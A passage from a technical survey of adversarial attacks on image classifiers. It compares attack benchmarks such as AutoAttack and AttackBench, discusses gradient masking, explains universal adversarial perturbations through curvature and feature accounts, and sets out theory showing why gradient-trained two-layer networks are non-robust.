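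The paper also measures variety with a diversity index computed from the last ten points the search visited. For a given distance θ, two points are connected if they are at most θ apart. The clustering coefficient C is the share of connected triples that form triangles, and it counts as 1 when every connected group is fully linked. The index is the average of 1 − C as θ runs from 0 to the diameter of the ball.

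For example, take three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2, in a ball of diameter 4. For θ between 1 and 2, the middle point is linked to both ends but the ends are not linked to each other, so 1 − C is 1. For other values of θ, 1 − C is 0, so the index is 1/4. Moving the middle point to 0.1 creates a tight pair and lowers the index to 0.1/4, or 0.025.

The conjugate-gradient attack had a higher index than Auto-PGD throughout the search on the networks shown. But three equidistant points score 0 however far apart they are, because all three sides of the triangle appear at the same θ. Random points in thousands of dimensions are nearly equidistant, so a widely scattered set can score close to 0. The index also measures differences in pixels, so the changes of label are better evidence that the network responds differently.

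Experiments that switched between update rules showed that the variety matters early in the run. The conjugate-gradient attack gained most over Auto-PGD on a network trained by a method called MMA, where it caused errors on 55.77% of images, compared with 49.67% for Auto-PGD. It kept the full gain when it used conjugate directions only during the initial phase, with steps of 2ε, and ordinary gradients afterwards. Starting with ordinary gradients and switching later gained little. Targeting lowered robust accuracy on this network more than conjugate directions did. Croce and Hein measured 50.26% robust accuracy with five untargeted Auto-PGD runs and 41.74% with nine targeted ones, whereas five conjugate-gradient runs left 44.23%.

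Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that β_k sometimes reached about 500. At such values, the previous direction outweighs the new gradient and the attack repeats itself. Their variant, ReACG, recalculates β_k from normalised gradients when it is too large, and spends longer on the wide search before its first check. ReACG beat both earlier attacks on more than 90% of 30 robust networks, with margins of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points over Auto-PGD and 0.1 to 0.4 over the original conjugate-gradient attack.

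### Results on the same networks

Several of these attacks have been tested on the same three networks: the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues published as challenges, and a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The robust accuracies in the table come from Gowal and colleagues (first three rows), Tashiro and colleagues (fourth row), and Croce and Hein (last row).

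| Attack | CIFAR-10, Mądry | CIFAR-10, TRADES | MNIST, Mądry |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, figure on the public leaderboard | 45.21% | 56.53% | 89.62% |
| PGD, many uniform restarts | 44.51% | 53.70% | 88.21% |
| MultiTargeted, same number of steps | 44.05% | 53.07% | 88.43% |
| Output Diversified Sampling, tuned | 44.00% | – | 88.13% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 53.08% | 88.50% |

The second and third rows used 180 runs of 1,000 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,800 on MNIST. Tuned diversified starts got a slightly lower figure on CIFAR-10 with only 20 runs of 150 steps, one-sixtieth of the computation. On MNIST, MultiTargeted did a little worse than plain PGD. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network's strong nonlinearity, which makes the number of restarts matter more than the choice of target.

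The conjecture that no first-order attack finds significantly better optima than PGD roughly holds for the networks that prompted it, provided that PGD has a very large budget. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack lowered accuracy by 0.51 percentage points more than 180 PGD runs did, or 51 of the 10,000 test images. On MNIST, the difference was eight images.

A better optimum affects accuracy only if it changes the label, so these figures are a poor measure of the losses themselves. Tashiro and colleagues compared the final losses directly on one CIFAR-10 image, with 100 runs from each kind of start, and found that they were more spread out with diversified starts. The narrow range that Mądry and colleagues saw may therefore be partly due to their uniform starts, though one image is weak evidence.

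PGD measures the robustness of other defences much less reliably. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six recently published ones, and diversified starts lowered accuracy by 0.84 to 16.97 percentage points more than the same number of uniform starts. For the defence with the largest gap, accuracy was 59.69% after a single PGD run, 56.49% after 20 uniform restarts and 39.52% after 20 diversified restarts. Someone who saw only the first two figures might have concluded that the search had nearly converged.

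### When the gradient is uninformative

An attack can also miss nearby errors because the gradient is zero or misleading, which researchers call gradient masking. More restarts may not help, since each run relies on the same faulty gradients.

Some cases come from the loss. For the CIFAR-10 defence whose cross-entropy gradients vanished through rounding, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 79.67% accuracy, barely below the 81.30% without an attack. Targeted Auto-PGD on the rescaled margin left 41.16%. In its untargeted form, this margin is

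(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same, whereas the ordinary margin is multiplied by that constant. Another defence had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted runs. The targeted runs also used a different loss, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of a bad gradient from that of a bad choice of label.

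A search that uses no gradients can help show whether the gradients are at fault. On one defence with 79.28% accuracy, FAB did not lower the accuracy, targeted Auto-PGD lowered it to 32.34%, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. When random search beats every gradient attack by this much, the gradients are probably at fault. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, targeted Auto-PGD lowered accuracy to 44.28% and Square Attack only to 53.10%, so the gradients there are clearly useful.

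On their MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, about two points lower than either version of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack did. The thresholds in the network's first layer probably contribute to this gap, because they set the gradient to zero for many dark pixels. But PGD with 1,800 restarts found slightly more errors than Square Attack, so the gradients do lead to the errors from enough starting points.

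### Standard evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual test, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, ranks models by it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images per model. Newer attacks such as MALT and ReACG find a few more errors or run faster, but they change the reported accuracy of most robust networks by less than a percentage point.

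Software mistakes can matter far more. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. On ImageNet with a per-pixel limit, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%. The two used different default losses. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

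The score compares attacks over a range of perturbation sizes. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found, and an attack scores 100% if it matches this on every image. With a per-pixel limit, targeted Auto-PGD scored highest, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100% under any of the limits tested, which supports running several together. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. Because attacks are scored against their own best results, a model error that all of them miss does not lower any score.

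## One perturbation that fools a classifier on many images

The attacks described so far each change a single image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found, for each of the six ImageNet networks they tried, one fixed change that alters the network's label on most images. If the same perturbation works on thousands of unrelated photographs, attacks on separate photographs may have something in common. Separate runs on one photograph may too, even though Mądry and colleagues found that the optima from such runs were nearly perpendicular.

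### Building a universal perturbation

The algorithm builds a perturbation v from a set of training images:

1. Start with v = 0 and take the first image x.
2. If adding v already changes the label of x, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that takes x + v across a decision boundary, add it to v, and project v back into the perturbation ball.
4. Go through the images repeatedly until v changes the labels of enough of them.

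For step 3, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a gradient attack called DeepFool. It treats the nearby boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats. They computed v from 10,000 training images, allowing each pixel to change by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, and tested it on 50,000 other images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when v is added.

| Network used to compute v | Fooling rate on that network | Range on the other five networks |
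|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The algorithm needs surprisingly few images. A perturbation computed from 500 images, or one for every two ImageNet labels, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

A second set of experiments limited the Euclidean length of v to 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of this length fooled 85% of images and a random one fooled 10%. But the universal perturbation was roughly 30 times as long as a typical image-specific one. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) ran DeepFool on AlexNet, which is nearly the same network as CaffeNet, and found image-specific perturbations with an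 average length of 64.

A network can also have more than one universal perturbation. Processing the training images in five different orders gave five perturbations for GoogLeNet, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images altered by ten universal perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled it on 76.2% of images. Another round of training didn't lower this rate, which was then 80.0%.

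The wrong labels are much less varied. For each ImageNet label, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which wrong label GoogLeNet gave to most of its images. The labels fell into separate clusters, and within each cluster most images received the same wrong label. The algorithm does not select these dominant labels. The researchers suggested that the labels occupy large regions of the input space, so a perturbation from almost anywhere is likely to end in one, but they did not measure the regions.

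### Shared directions in the decision boundary

The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the decision boundary at the point where they meet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed this perpendicular, or normal, for many images and looked for directions the normals shared. A few directions accounted for much of the normals' length. A random vector of length 2,000 built from the 100 most common directions fooled the classifier on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector.

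In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) then asked whether shared normals were enough. They proved that if the boundaries are flat and the normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace, some perturbation v of length proportional to √m crosses the boundary for most images, although some images may need v and others −v. In a linear classifier with two labels, for example, a single v can push images across the boundary from one side only. Random noise needs a length proportional to √d, where d is the number of pixel values.

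Curvature removes this difficulty. Suppose an image lies 1 unit from the boundary and v runs parallel to the boundary at its nearest point. Moving along v never reaches a flat boundary, but if the boundary curves around the image in a circle of radius R, moving √(2R − 1) units along v in either direction reaches it. For R = 50, this is about 10 units. A direction in which the boundary curves like this around most images is therefore a universal perturbation, whether it is added or subtracted.

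To test the idea, the group measured the boundary's curvature near 100 CIFAR-10 images for LeNet, a small convolutional network, and found the directions with the strongest average curvature. Random vectors built from a few of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors built from shared normals did worse. The 2016 algorithm also produced perturbations along strongly curved directions, although it does not use curvature.

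This is good evidence that strongly curved directions are universal perturbations, but weaker evidence that the curvature makes them universal. Jetley and colleagues reproduced their main results with directions from ordinary DeepFool perturbations, without measuring curvature. They noticed that a direction with strong curvature near an image also tends to have a steep slope over a wide interval, so measuring curvature may just be one way to find the directions the network is most sensitive to.

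Results on MNIST also suggest that strong curvature is not always necessary. In *A Method for Computing Class-Wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) fitted planes to the boundaries between pairs of labels, and 38 of 81 fits were close (R² of at least 0.9). Their perturbations, computed by treating the network as linear, fooled the classifier on 87% of MNIST images.

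### Directions that the network uses to classify

Jetley and colleagues applied the curvature analysis to each label separately, finding the directions in which the boundary between that label and all others curved most. They then recorded the label's logit as they moved images along these directions. One CIFAR-10 direction looks like faint diamond stripes. Adding or subtracting enough of it changes the label of a deer photograph to "frog".

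The logit followed a similar curve for most images, shifted up or down. Jetley and colleagues describe this as an approximate sum,

logit(x) ≈ G(s) + H(rest of x),

where s is the amount of the direction present in the image. Since G does not depend on the rest of the image, a change in s has about the same effect on a deer as on a ship. This explains how a perturbation can be universal without being adapted to any image.

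They then tested whether the same directions matter for ordinary classification by keeping only the images' components along chosen directions. A fairly small number of strongly curved directions often preserved most of the accuracy, while the flattest ones preserved little. Most of the length of adversarial perturbations also lay along the directions most useful for classification. DeepFool needed much larger perturbations when they confined it to directions that contributed little to accuracy.

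Jetley and colleagues conclude that a defence that discards these directions must also lose accuracy. In one test, they shrank AlexNet's input images from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarged them again. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and only 41.65% of perturbations computed for the original network still worked. Making the perturbations ten times as long raised this to 88.30%. The experiments establish the overlap for normally trained networks, but don't show that every accurate network must depend on the same directions.

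### Perturbations as features of a label

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed the perturbation to the network without any image and correlated the resulting logits with those for the perturbed image across all 1,000 ImageNet labels. For a universal perturbation targeting "sea lion" on VGG-19, the logits of the perturbed image correlated strongly with those of the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those of the original image. The researchers concluded that the perturbation contains features of a sea lion and that the image acts as background noise.

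If so, the images used to compute the perturbation should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations for GoogLeNet using ImageNet and three unrelated photograph collections. Averaged over eight target labels, the ImageNet perturbations made GoogLeNet assign the target label to 59.9% of test images, and those from the other collections did so for between 58.9% and 60.0%. Plain white images and random noise worked less well as backgrounds, so the choice of image matters somewhat.

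In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found similar dominance inside the network. They measured the entropy of each layer's activations, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. In deep layers, adding a universal perturbation to images lowered this entropy to near that of the perturbation alone. They then trained seven networks further on images altered to lower this entropy. The average success rate of targeted universal perturbations fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 2 percentage points. The training images contained no universal perturbations, which supports a link between low entropy and the attack. But training on many kinds of gradient-based perturbation increases robustness, so entropy may not explain all of the improvement.

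Transfer between networks fits the feature account less well. Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation on ResNet-152 that made the network classify 70.20% of images as "sea lion". On AlexNet, the same perturbation changed the label of 54.46% of images, but only 0.03% of images were labelled "sea lion". Between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, the targeted rate was 14% in one direction and 45% in the other. The sea lion features are therefore largely specific to one network or family, and something less specific must cause most of the errors elsewhere.

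The curvature and feature accounts also imply different effects from subtracting the perturbation. If the perturbation consists of sea lion features, subtracting it should make that label less likely, but Jetley and colleagues found directions that raise a label's score whether they are added or subtracted. Both accounts may be right about different perturbations, because a targeted universal perturbation does not have to follow the most curved directions.

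A more recent explanation starts with superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that the features overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that changing robustness also changed superposition. For the larger ResNet-18, the experiments established only the effect of robustness on superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) derives how much an attack should alter each input feature i:

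size of change ∝ |w_i · (w_k − w_j)|,

where w_i is the vector that represents the feature and w_k and w_j are the vectors of the two labels. PGD perturbations matched the predicted directions. The formula does not depend on the particular image, so it predicts that attacks between the same two labels will share a pattern.

### Image-specific perturbations behave differently

Zhang and colleagues repeated their logit comparison with perturbations that PGD had computed for individual images, and found nearly the reverse. The perturbed image's logits correlated more with those of the original image, and only weakly with those of the perturbation alone. An image-specific perturbation apparently produces the features of the wrong label only when combined with its image.

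Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared universal and image-specific perturbations, using PGD with the same size limits and ten broad ImageNet classes. The universal perturbations contained recognisable pieces of their target, such as birds and cat heads, and the most recognisable patches accounted for most of their effect. Universal perturbations still had some effect when shifted across the image, but the success rate of image-specific ones fell to the chance rate of 10% when they were shifted by more than eight pixels.

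Yet a new network learned more from image-specific perturbations than from universal ones. Park and colleagues added targeted perturbations to training images, labelled each image with its target, and trained a network on the result. The network classified 74.5% of normal test images correctly if the perturbations were image-specific, and 23.2% if they were universal. When each perturbation had to work on a small group of images, accuracy was 57.4% for groups of 8, 34.3% for groups of 16 and 21.8% for groups of 32. Image-specific perturbations also transferred to other networks more often.

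So an image-specific attack exploits many patterns that are useful for classification but absent from a universal perturbation. Part of the gap may be due to repetition, since a network can learn to recognise a few repeated universal patterns without learning anything that helps on normal images. Either way, a universal perturbation is a poor summary of what image-specific attacks do.

### How far perturbations for one label align

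An intermediate case is the class-wise universal perturbation, a single change meant to work on all images with the same correct label. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proves that such perturbations exist for linear classifiers. Gupta and colleagues computed them for deep networks by pretending that the network is linear. They removed the activation functions and replaced max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of a layer, with averaging. The network then reduces to a matrix U with one row u_i per label, and for correct label j the perturbation is

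ε sign( average of the other rows − u_j ).

For a ReLU network without pooling, removing the activation functions is equivalent to treating every neuron as on. The perturbation therefore doesn't depend on which neurons an image actually activates. It still fooled five ImageNet networks on between 34% and 52% of images. On VGG-16 it fooled 46%, compared with 99% for an attack that used the gradient at each image. The perturbation's success rate on VGG-16 varied widely by label, and was below 20% for 77 labels and above 80% for 37.

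*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) found that class-wise perturbations, each made for images of one class, also fool the network very effectively on images from other classes.

*ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely image-specific perturbations align by comparing targeted PGD perturbations computed on different images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, perturbations correlated more strongly when they shared both the correct label and the target. Guesmi and colleagues then started new attacks from the perturbation that correlated best with the others for the same pair of labels. After ten steps on MNIST, accuracy was 13.7% with this start and 47% with a random one. After twenty steps on CIFAR-10, it was 0% with either. The shared pattern speeds up the search but doesn't necessarily lead it to errors that a longer run would miss.

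*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a linear classifier can identify the target label from the perturbation with high accuracy, and more accurately than the best linear classifier can label the original images. The paper proves that, for randomly initialised two-layer networks, a linear classifier can separate the perturbations perfectly by target label. This requires perturbations with different target labels to differ consistently, but that difference can be a small part of each perturbation.

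Adversarial training seems to weaken the alignment. On a normally trained MNIST network, Gupta and colleagues found that a few directions contained much of the length of one-step perturbations, and random vectors built from the top five fooled the network on 36% of images. After adversarial training, the perturbations were spread over more directions and the corresponding rate was 1.7%. The wider spread is better evidence of weaker alignment than the lower rate, which proves little because an adversarially trained network resists most perturbations of this size.

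### Averaging perturbations across 270 networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) kept the image fixed and varied the network in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they attacked ten slightly noisy copies on each of 270 networks and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. A single perturbation looked like noise, but the average of untargeted ones usually showed the object in the photograph with its contrast reversed, so adding it would partly cancel the object.

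People who saw only the averaged perturbations for one of the attacks chose the correct label out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. A perturbation from one network lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while an averaged perturbation of the same size lowered it to 13.2%. The part inside the object's outline lowered accuracy more than the part outside.

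These features belong to the original label. Targeted attacks can add features of the target label, such as a larger and redder crest when the attack changes the label from hen to cock. For very different labels, such as car and snake, Menn and colleagues found that the networks changed the image in different ways and the features tended to cancel out in the average. Attacks with the same target label therefore do not always produce the same pattern on different networks. Because the study averaged over networks, it also cannot show that repeated runs on one network share a pattern.

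### A shared direction at an angle of 84 degrees

Alignment of this kind is compatible with the near-right angles between optima, as the earlier example of 78 shared pixels showed. The shared part can also extend over every pixel. Suppose that each perturbation has length 1 and consists of a shared direction u, which carries 10% of the squared length, and an unrelated remainder r_i of length 1:

δ_i = √0.1 u + √0.9 r_i.

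The unrelated parts of two perturbations are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the perturbations is again about 0.1, which is an angle of 84°. If every value in a CIFAR-10 perturbation is +ε or −ε, a cosine of 0.1 means that two perturbations agree on 55% of their values. This slight agreement is hard to see, but a cosine of 0.1 is more than five standard deviations above chance, because the cosine between random vectors in 3,072 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.018.

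The shared part can still cause the whole error. If the gap between two logits changes only along u, the remainder has no effect, and δ_i changes the gap about 18 times as much as a typical random perturbation of the same length.

Averaging reveals u because the unrelated parts cancel. In an average of n perturbations, the shared direction accounts for a fraction 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n) of the squared length, which is 50% for nine perturbations and 92% for a hundred. Menn and colleagues observed a smaller effect when they averaged over 270 networks. Within the object's outline, cosines between perturbations from different attack methods ranged from 0.13 to 0.31 on a single network and from 0.43 to 0.64 after averaging. The simple model predicts that a cosine of 0.13 would rise to about 0.98. So either much of the initial similarity was specific to the single network, or each attack method adds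 its own pattern that averaging doesn't remove.

Neighbouring pixels in a smooth perturbation vary together, so large cosines are more likely by chance than they are between random vectors. Guesmi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing pairs of perturbations with the same labels against pairs with different labels. If both u and −u raise the score of the wrong label, as in the frog example, runs may use them equally often, and the average cosine will be near zero even though the runs share a direction. Averaging the squared cosines would avoid this cancellation. A direct test would group the optima around one image by their wrong label and compare the squared cosines within and between groups.

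## A two-layer network where the shared direction can be calculated

The model at the end of the previous section assumed a shared direction that causes the error in every perturbation. For some two-layer networks, such a direction can be calculated from the training data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data that fall into k clusters, each with one of two labels. It proves that the trained network labels new inputs correctly, but that a small step along one fixed direction flips the label of inputs from every cluster.

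### The calculation for a linear classifier

A linear classifier is enough to show the idea. Let the cluster centres μ₁ to μ_k be perpendicular to each other and have length √d, where d is the number of input values. Cluster q has the label y_q, which is +1 or −1. The classifier predicts the sign of the score

s(x) = Σ y_q (μ_q · x)/d.

At the centre of a cluster, the terms for all the other clusters are zero, so the score equals the cluster's own label and the prediction is right.

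Subtracting z = (1/k) Σ y_q μ_q from a positive centre moves the input to the decision boundary, because each of the k terms in z lowers the score by 1/k, taking it from 1 to 0. Adding z to a negative centre also moves the input to the boundary. Since z is a sum of k perpendicular pieces of length √d/k, its length is √(d/k) by Pythagoras' theorem.

With 100 clusters, z has length 0.1√d, a tenth of the length of the input. A nearest-centre classifier would withstand much larger changes. Two centres are √(2d) apart, so an input at one centre has to move half that distance, about 0.71√d, before another centre is equally close. Subtracting z from a positive input leaves 99% of its own centre, adds 1% of each negative centre and removes 1% of each of the other positive centres. The linear classifier adds up all 100 of these small changes.

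### Why training favours averages

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some of these solutions rather than others, even though the loss does not favour them.

Frei and colleagues use a known result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It applies to the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yN(x))), and the exponential loss, exp(−yN(x)), where N(x) is the network's output. Once the average loss on n training examples is below 1/n, the network labels all of them correctly. From then on the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

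minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Here θ is the vector of all the weights and biases. The conditions are called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Every minimum meets them, but other points can too.

So training favours networks that separate the examples using small weights, which is different from keeping the decision boundary far from the inputs. The table compares three networks for 100 clusters, half of them positive, with d = 10,000. All three output exactly +1 or −1 at the cluster centres. The measure of weight size is ½‖θ‖², with the weights balanced between the two layers to make it as small as possible.

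| Hidden neurons | Cost | Smallest change that brings the output to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Two, one for the average of each label's centres | 0.14 | 10 |
| One per cluster, without biases | 1 | 14 |
| One per cluster, each with a bias of −1 | 100 | 50 |

The biases make the third network robust. They keep each neuron off until an input contains at least half of that neuron's centre, so small amounts of many centres have no effect. But they are the main reason this network's parameter norm is so large. The first network has the smallest norm because a single neuron covers 50 clusters, and it is also the easiest to attack. The second and third networks follow a worked example in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022).

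### The theorem

The theorem of Frei and colleagues covers every network that meets the KKT conditions, whether or not it has the lowest cost. It makes these assumptions:

- Each input comes from one of k equally likely clusters. It is the cluster's centre, of length √d, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate.
- The clusters are few and nearly perpendicular: k (max |μ_i · μ_j| + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10, where the maximum is over pairs of different clusters.
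- Each label belongs to at least a fraction c > 0 of the clusters.
- There are n ≥ k ln² d training examples. For chosen error probabilities δ and ε, d is large enough that 1/δ ≤ d^(ln d − 1)/3 and that n is at most the smallest of √(δ/3) e^(d/32), (√δ/3) d^(ln d/4) and (ε/4) d^(ln d/2).
- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases, of any width, and its weights meet the KKT conditions.

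Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, there is a vector

z = η Σ y_q μ_q, with η > 0 and length at most of order √(d/(c²k)),

such that the network gives x and x − yz different labels for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new inputs x with label y.

The direction depends only on the centres and their labels, so it is a universal perturbation, apart from the change of sign between the two labels, and it transfers to every network that training could reach on such data. A linear classifier would also use this direction to tell the labels apart. The same assumptions guarantee good accuracy on new inputs. Frei and colleagues construct an equally accurate network that resists changes of up to √d/8, so the vulnerability comes from the solution that training selects.

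The proof rests on what the KKT conditions imply for each neuron. Its weight vector must be a weighted sum of the training inputs that turn it on:

w_j = Σ λ_i y_i v_j φ_ij x_i.

Here v_j is the output weight of neuron j, and φ_ij is 1 if input i turns the neuron on and 0 if it does not, or any value from 0 to 1 at the bend of the ReLU. λ_i is zero unless the output for example i is exactly at the required margin. The weight vector of a neuron with a positive output weight therefore adds positive examples and subtracts negative ones. Frei and colleagues show that, summed over such neurons, the coefficients for different clusters are of the same order of magnitude. No cluster dominates, so the network is sensitive to all k centres. Its output on a typical input is at most a constant, while a step of length t along z changes the output by at least the order of t√(c²k/d).

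### What a gradient attack finds in such a network

In the linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere and parallel to z. An attack with Euclidean steps follows this direction from any starting point and reaches the boundary after moving a distance of about 0.1√d. The attack shows that the classifier sums over clusters, but not how it treats any individual cluster.

Suppose the classifier also had a neuron that turns on only when an input from cluster 7 has moved 0.2√d along a direction u perpendicular to all the centres, and that this neuron then changes the label. At the centre of cluster 7 the neuron is off, so the gradient has no component along u. Random starts hardly help. For a CIFAR-10 image, 0.2√d is about 11, whereas a random perturbation of that total length typically has a component along u of only 0.2. The attack would find the averaged direction every time and never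 turn the neuron on. (The theorem does not say that trained networks contain such neurons. It also proves only that z works, and does not follow the path of an attack.)

The two-neuron network in the table is nonlinear, but its gradient can take only four values, depending on which neurons are on: zero, either label's average, or a combination of both averages. If the negative neuron is off at the start, an attack on a positive input can only lower the positive neuron's activation. With Euclidean steps, the attack stalls at an output of 0, where both neurons are off. A restart that begins with both neurons on crosses the boundary without stalling.

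### From training points to feature averaging

Vardi and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for m individual training points instead of clusters. If the points are nearly perpendicular, one vector of length at most of order √(d/(c²m)) flips the predicted class of all of them. But m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product between two points, so the training set must have fewer examples than each input has values. The theorem also doesn't cover new inputs. Frei and colleagues removed both restrictions by requiring the cluster centres, rather than the examples, to be nearly perpendicular.

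The earlier result seems to hold well beyond the conditions its proof covers. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples, which is over 31,000 for d = 1,000. At least 92% of the examples ended up with margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single vector much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of these. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

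These theorems describe the end of training but not how the neurons come to represent averages. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) explains this for networks that start with very small weights. Early in training, the neurons change direction while they are still small. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the sum of the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. All active examples affect its direction equally, so the neuron settles near the average of the positive centres before it grows.

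This suggests changing how much each example influences a neuron. Min and Vidal replaced ReLU(w · x) with ReLU(w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1), which for p = 3 gives more influence to the examples closest to the neuron's direction. In an experiment with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, neurons with p = 1 (the ordinary ReLU) learned the two averages, and those with p = 3 learned individual centres. For centres of length 1, the idealised p = 1 network fails at a distance of about 1/√k, and the idealised p = 3 network at about 0.71. Apart from the scale, these match the distances for the linear and nearest-centre classifiers above.

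Min and Vidal only conjectured that training reaches these networks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the ReLU case for ordinary gradient descent with a fixed output layer and exactly perpendicular centres. After a finite number of steps, every neuron's weight vector is close to a multiple of the sum of one label's centres, and a change of order √(d/k) flips the predicted label of almost every input. The proof assumes a very small step size, very small initial weights, and d at least of order k¹⁰.

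Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels solve the problem. When a similar network is trained to predict the cluster instead of the label, each neuron learns a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each label then gives a classifier that resists changes of order √d. The implicit bias of gradient descent helps here, because it leads to this robust network even though another network could predict every cluster correctly and still fail under changes of order √(d/k).

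### Perturbations confined to a few directions

The clustered data have one direction that works for every input. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) asked more generally how many inputs an attacker can flip by moving only within a chosen subspace V. A universal perturbation is the case where V has one dimension.

Two quantities determine their answer. The margin f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ is the distance to the boundary if the output f were linear. The alignment α is the length of the part of the unit gradient that lies in V. For a linear f, an attacker confined to V has to travel the margin divided by α. For smooth functions, if the alignment is at least α for all but a fraction δ of inputs, the share that a change of length ε can flip is at least

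(share of inputs with margin at most αε/2) − δ − γ,

where γ is the share of inputs with gradients shorter than some β. The bound holds for ε up to αβ/L, where L limits how fast the gradient changes.

A random subspace of r dimensions has an alignment of about √(r/d). For 100 random directions on CIFAR-10 this is 0.18, so an attacker restricted to them needs perturbations about 5.5 times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. In the linear classifier above, the single direction z has an alignment of 1. For other networks, Dohmatob and colleagues find good directions by collecting gradients at many inputs and taking the directions these gradients have most in common. On a convolutional network that separates the MNIST digits 0 and 8, one direction stood out, and the number of images whose predicted label flipped rose rapidly as the perturbation along it grew. This is unsurprising for two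 such different digits, and a classifier with many labels would be a harder test.

Another of their theorems greatly overestimates how often small perturbations change the labels of real images. If a decision region were a ball with inputs spread evenly through it, then at ImageNet's dimension, a step of 4% of the ball's radius in any direction, even a random one, would take almost all of the inputs out of the region. But in the previous section's experiments, random perturbations of about 4% of the average image's length changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

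A shared direction can also be unrelated to the clusters. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, considered data confined to a linear subspace. Training never changes the part of a first-layer weight vector perpendicular to this subspace, because no example has a component there. These parts keep their random initial values, and together they form a direction that can flip the classification of any input. MNIST roughly fits this description, since 153 of its 784 dimensions contain 95% of the variance.

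Smaller initial weights protect against this perturbation, but the averaged direction still works under Li and colleagues' assumption that the initial weights are tiny. The leftover direction also differs between networks with different random starts, so it should transfer poorly between them, while the averaged direction should transfer well.

### Deep networks and real images

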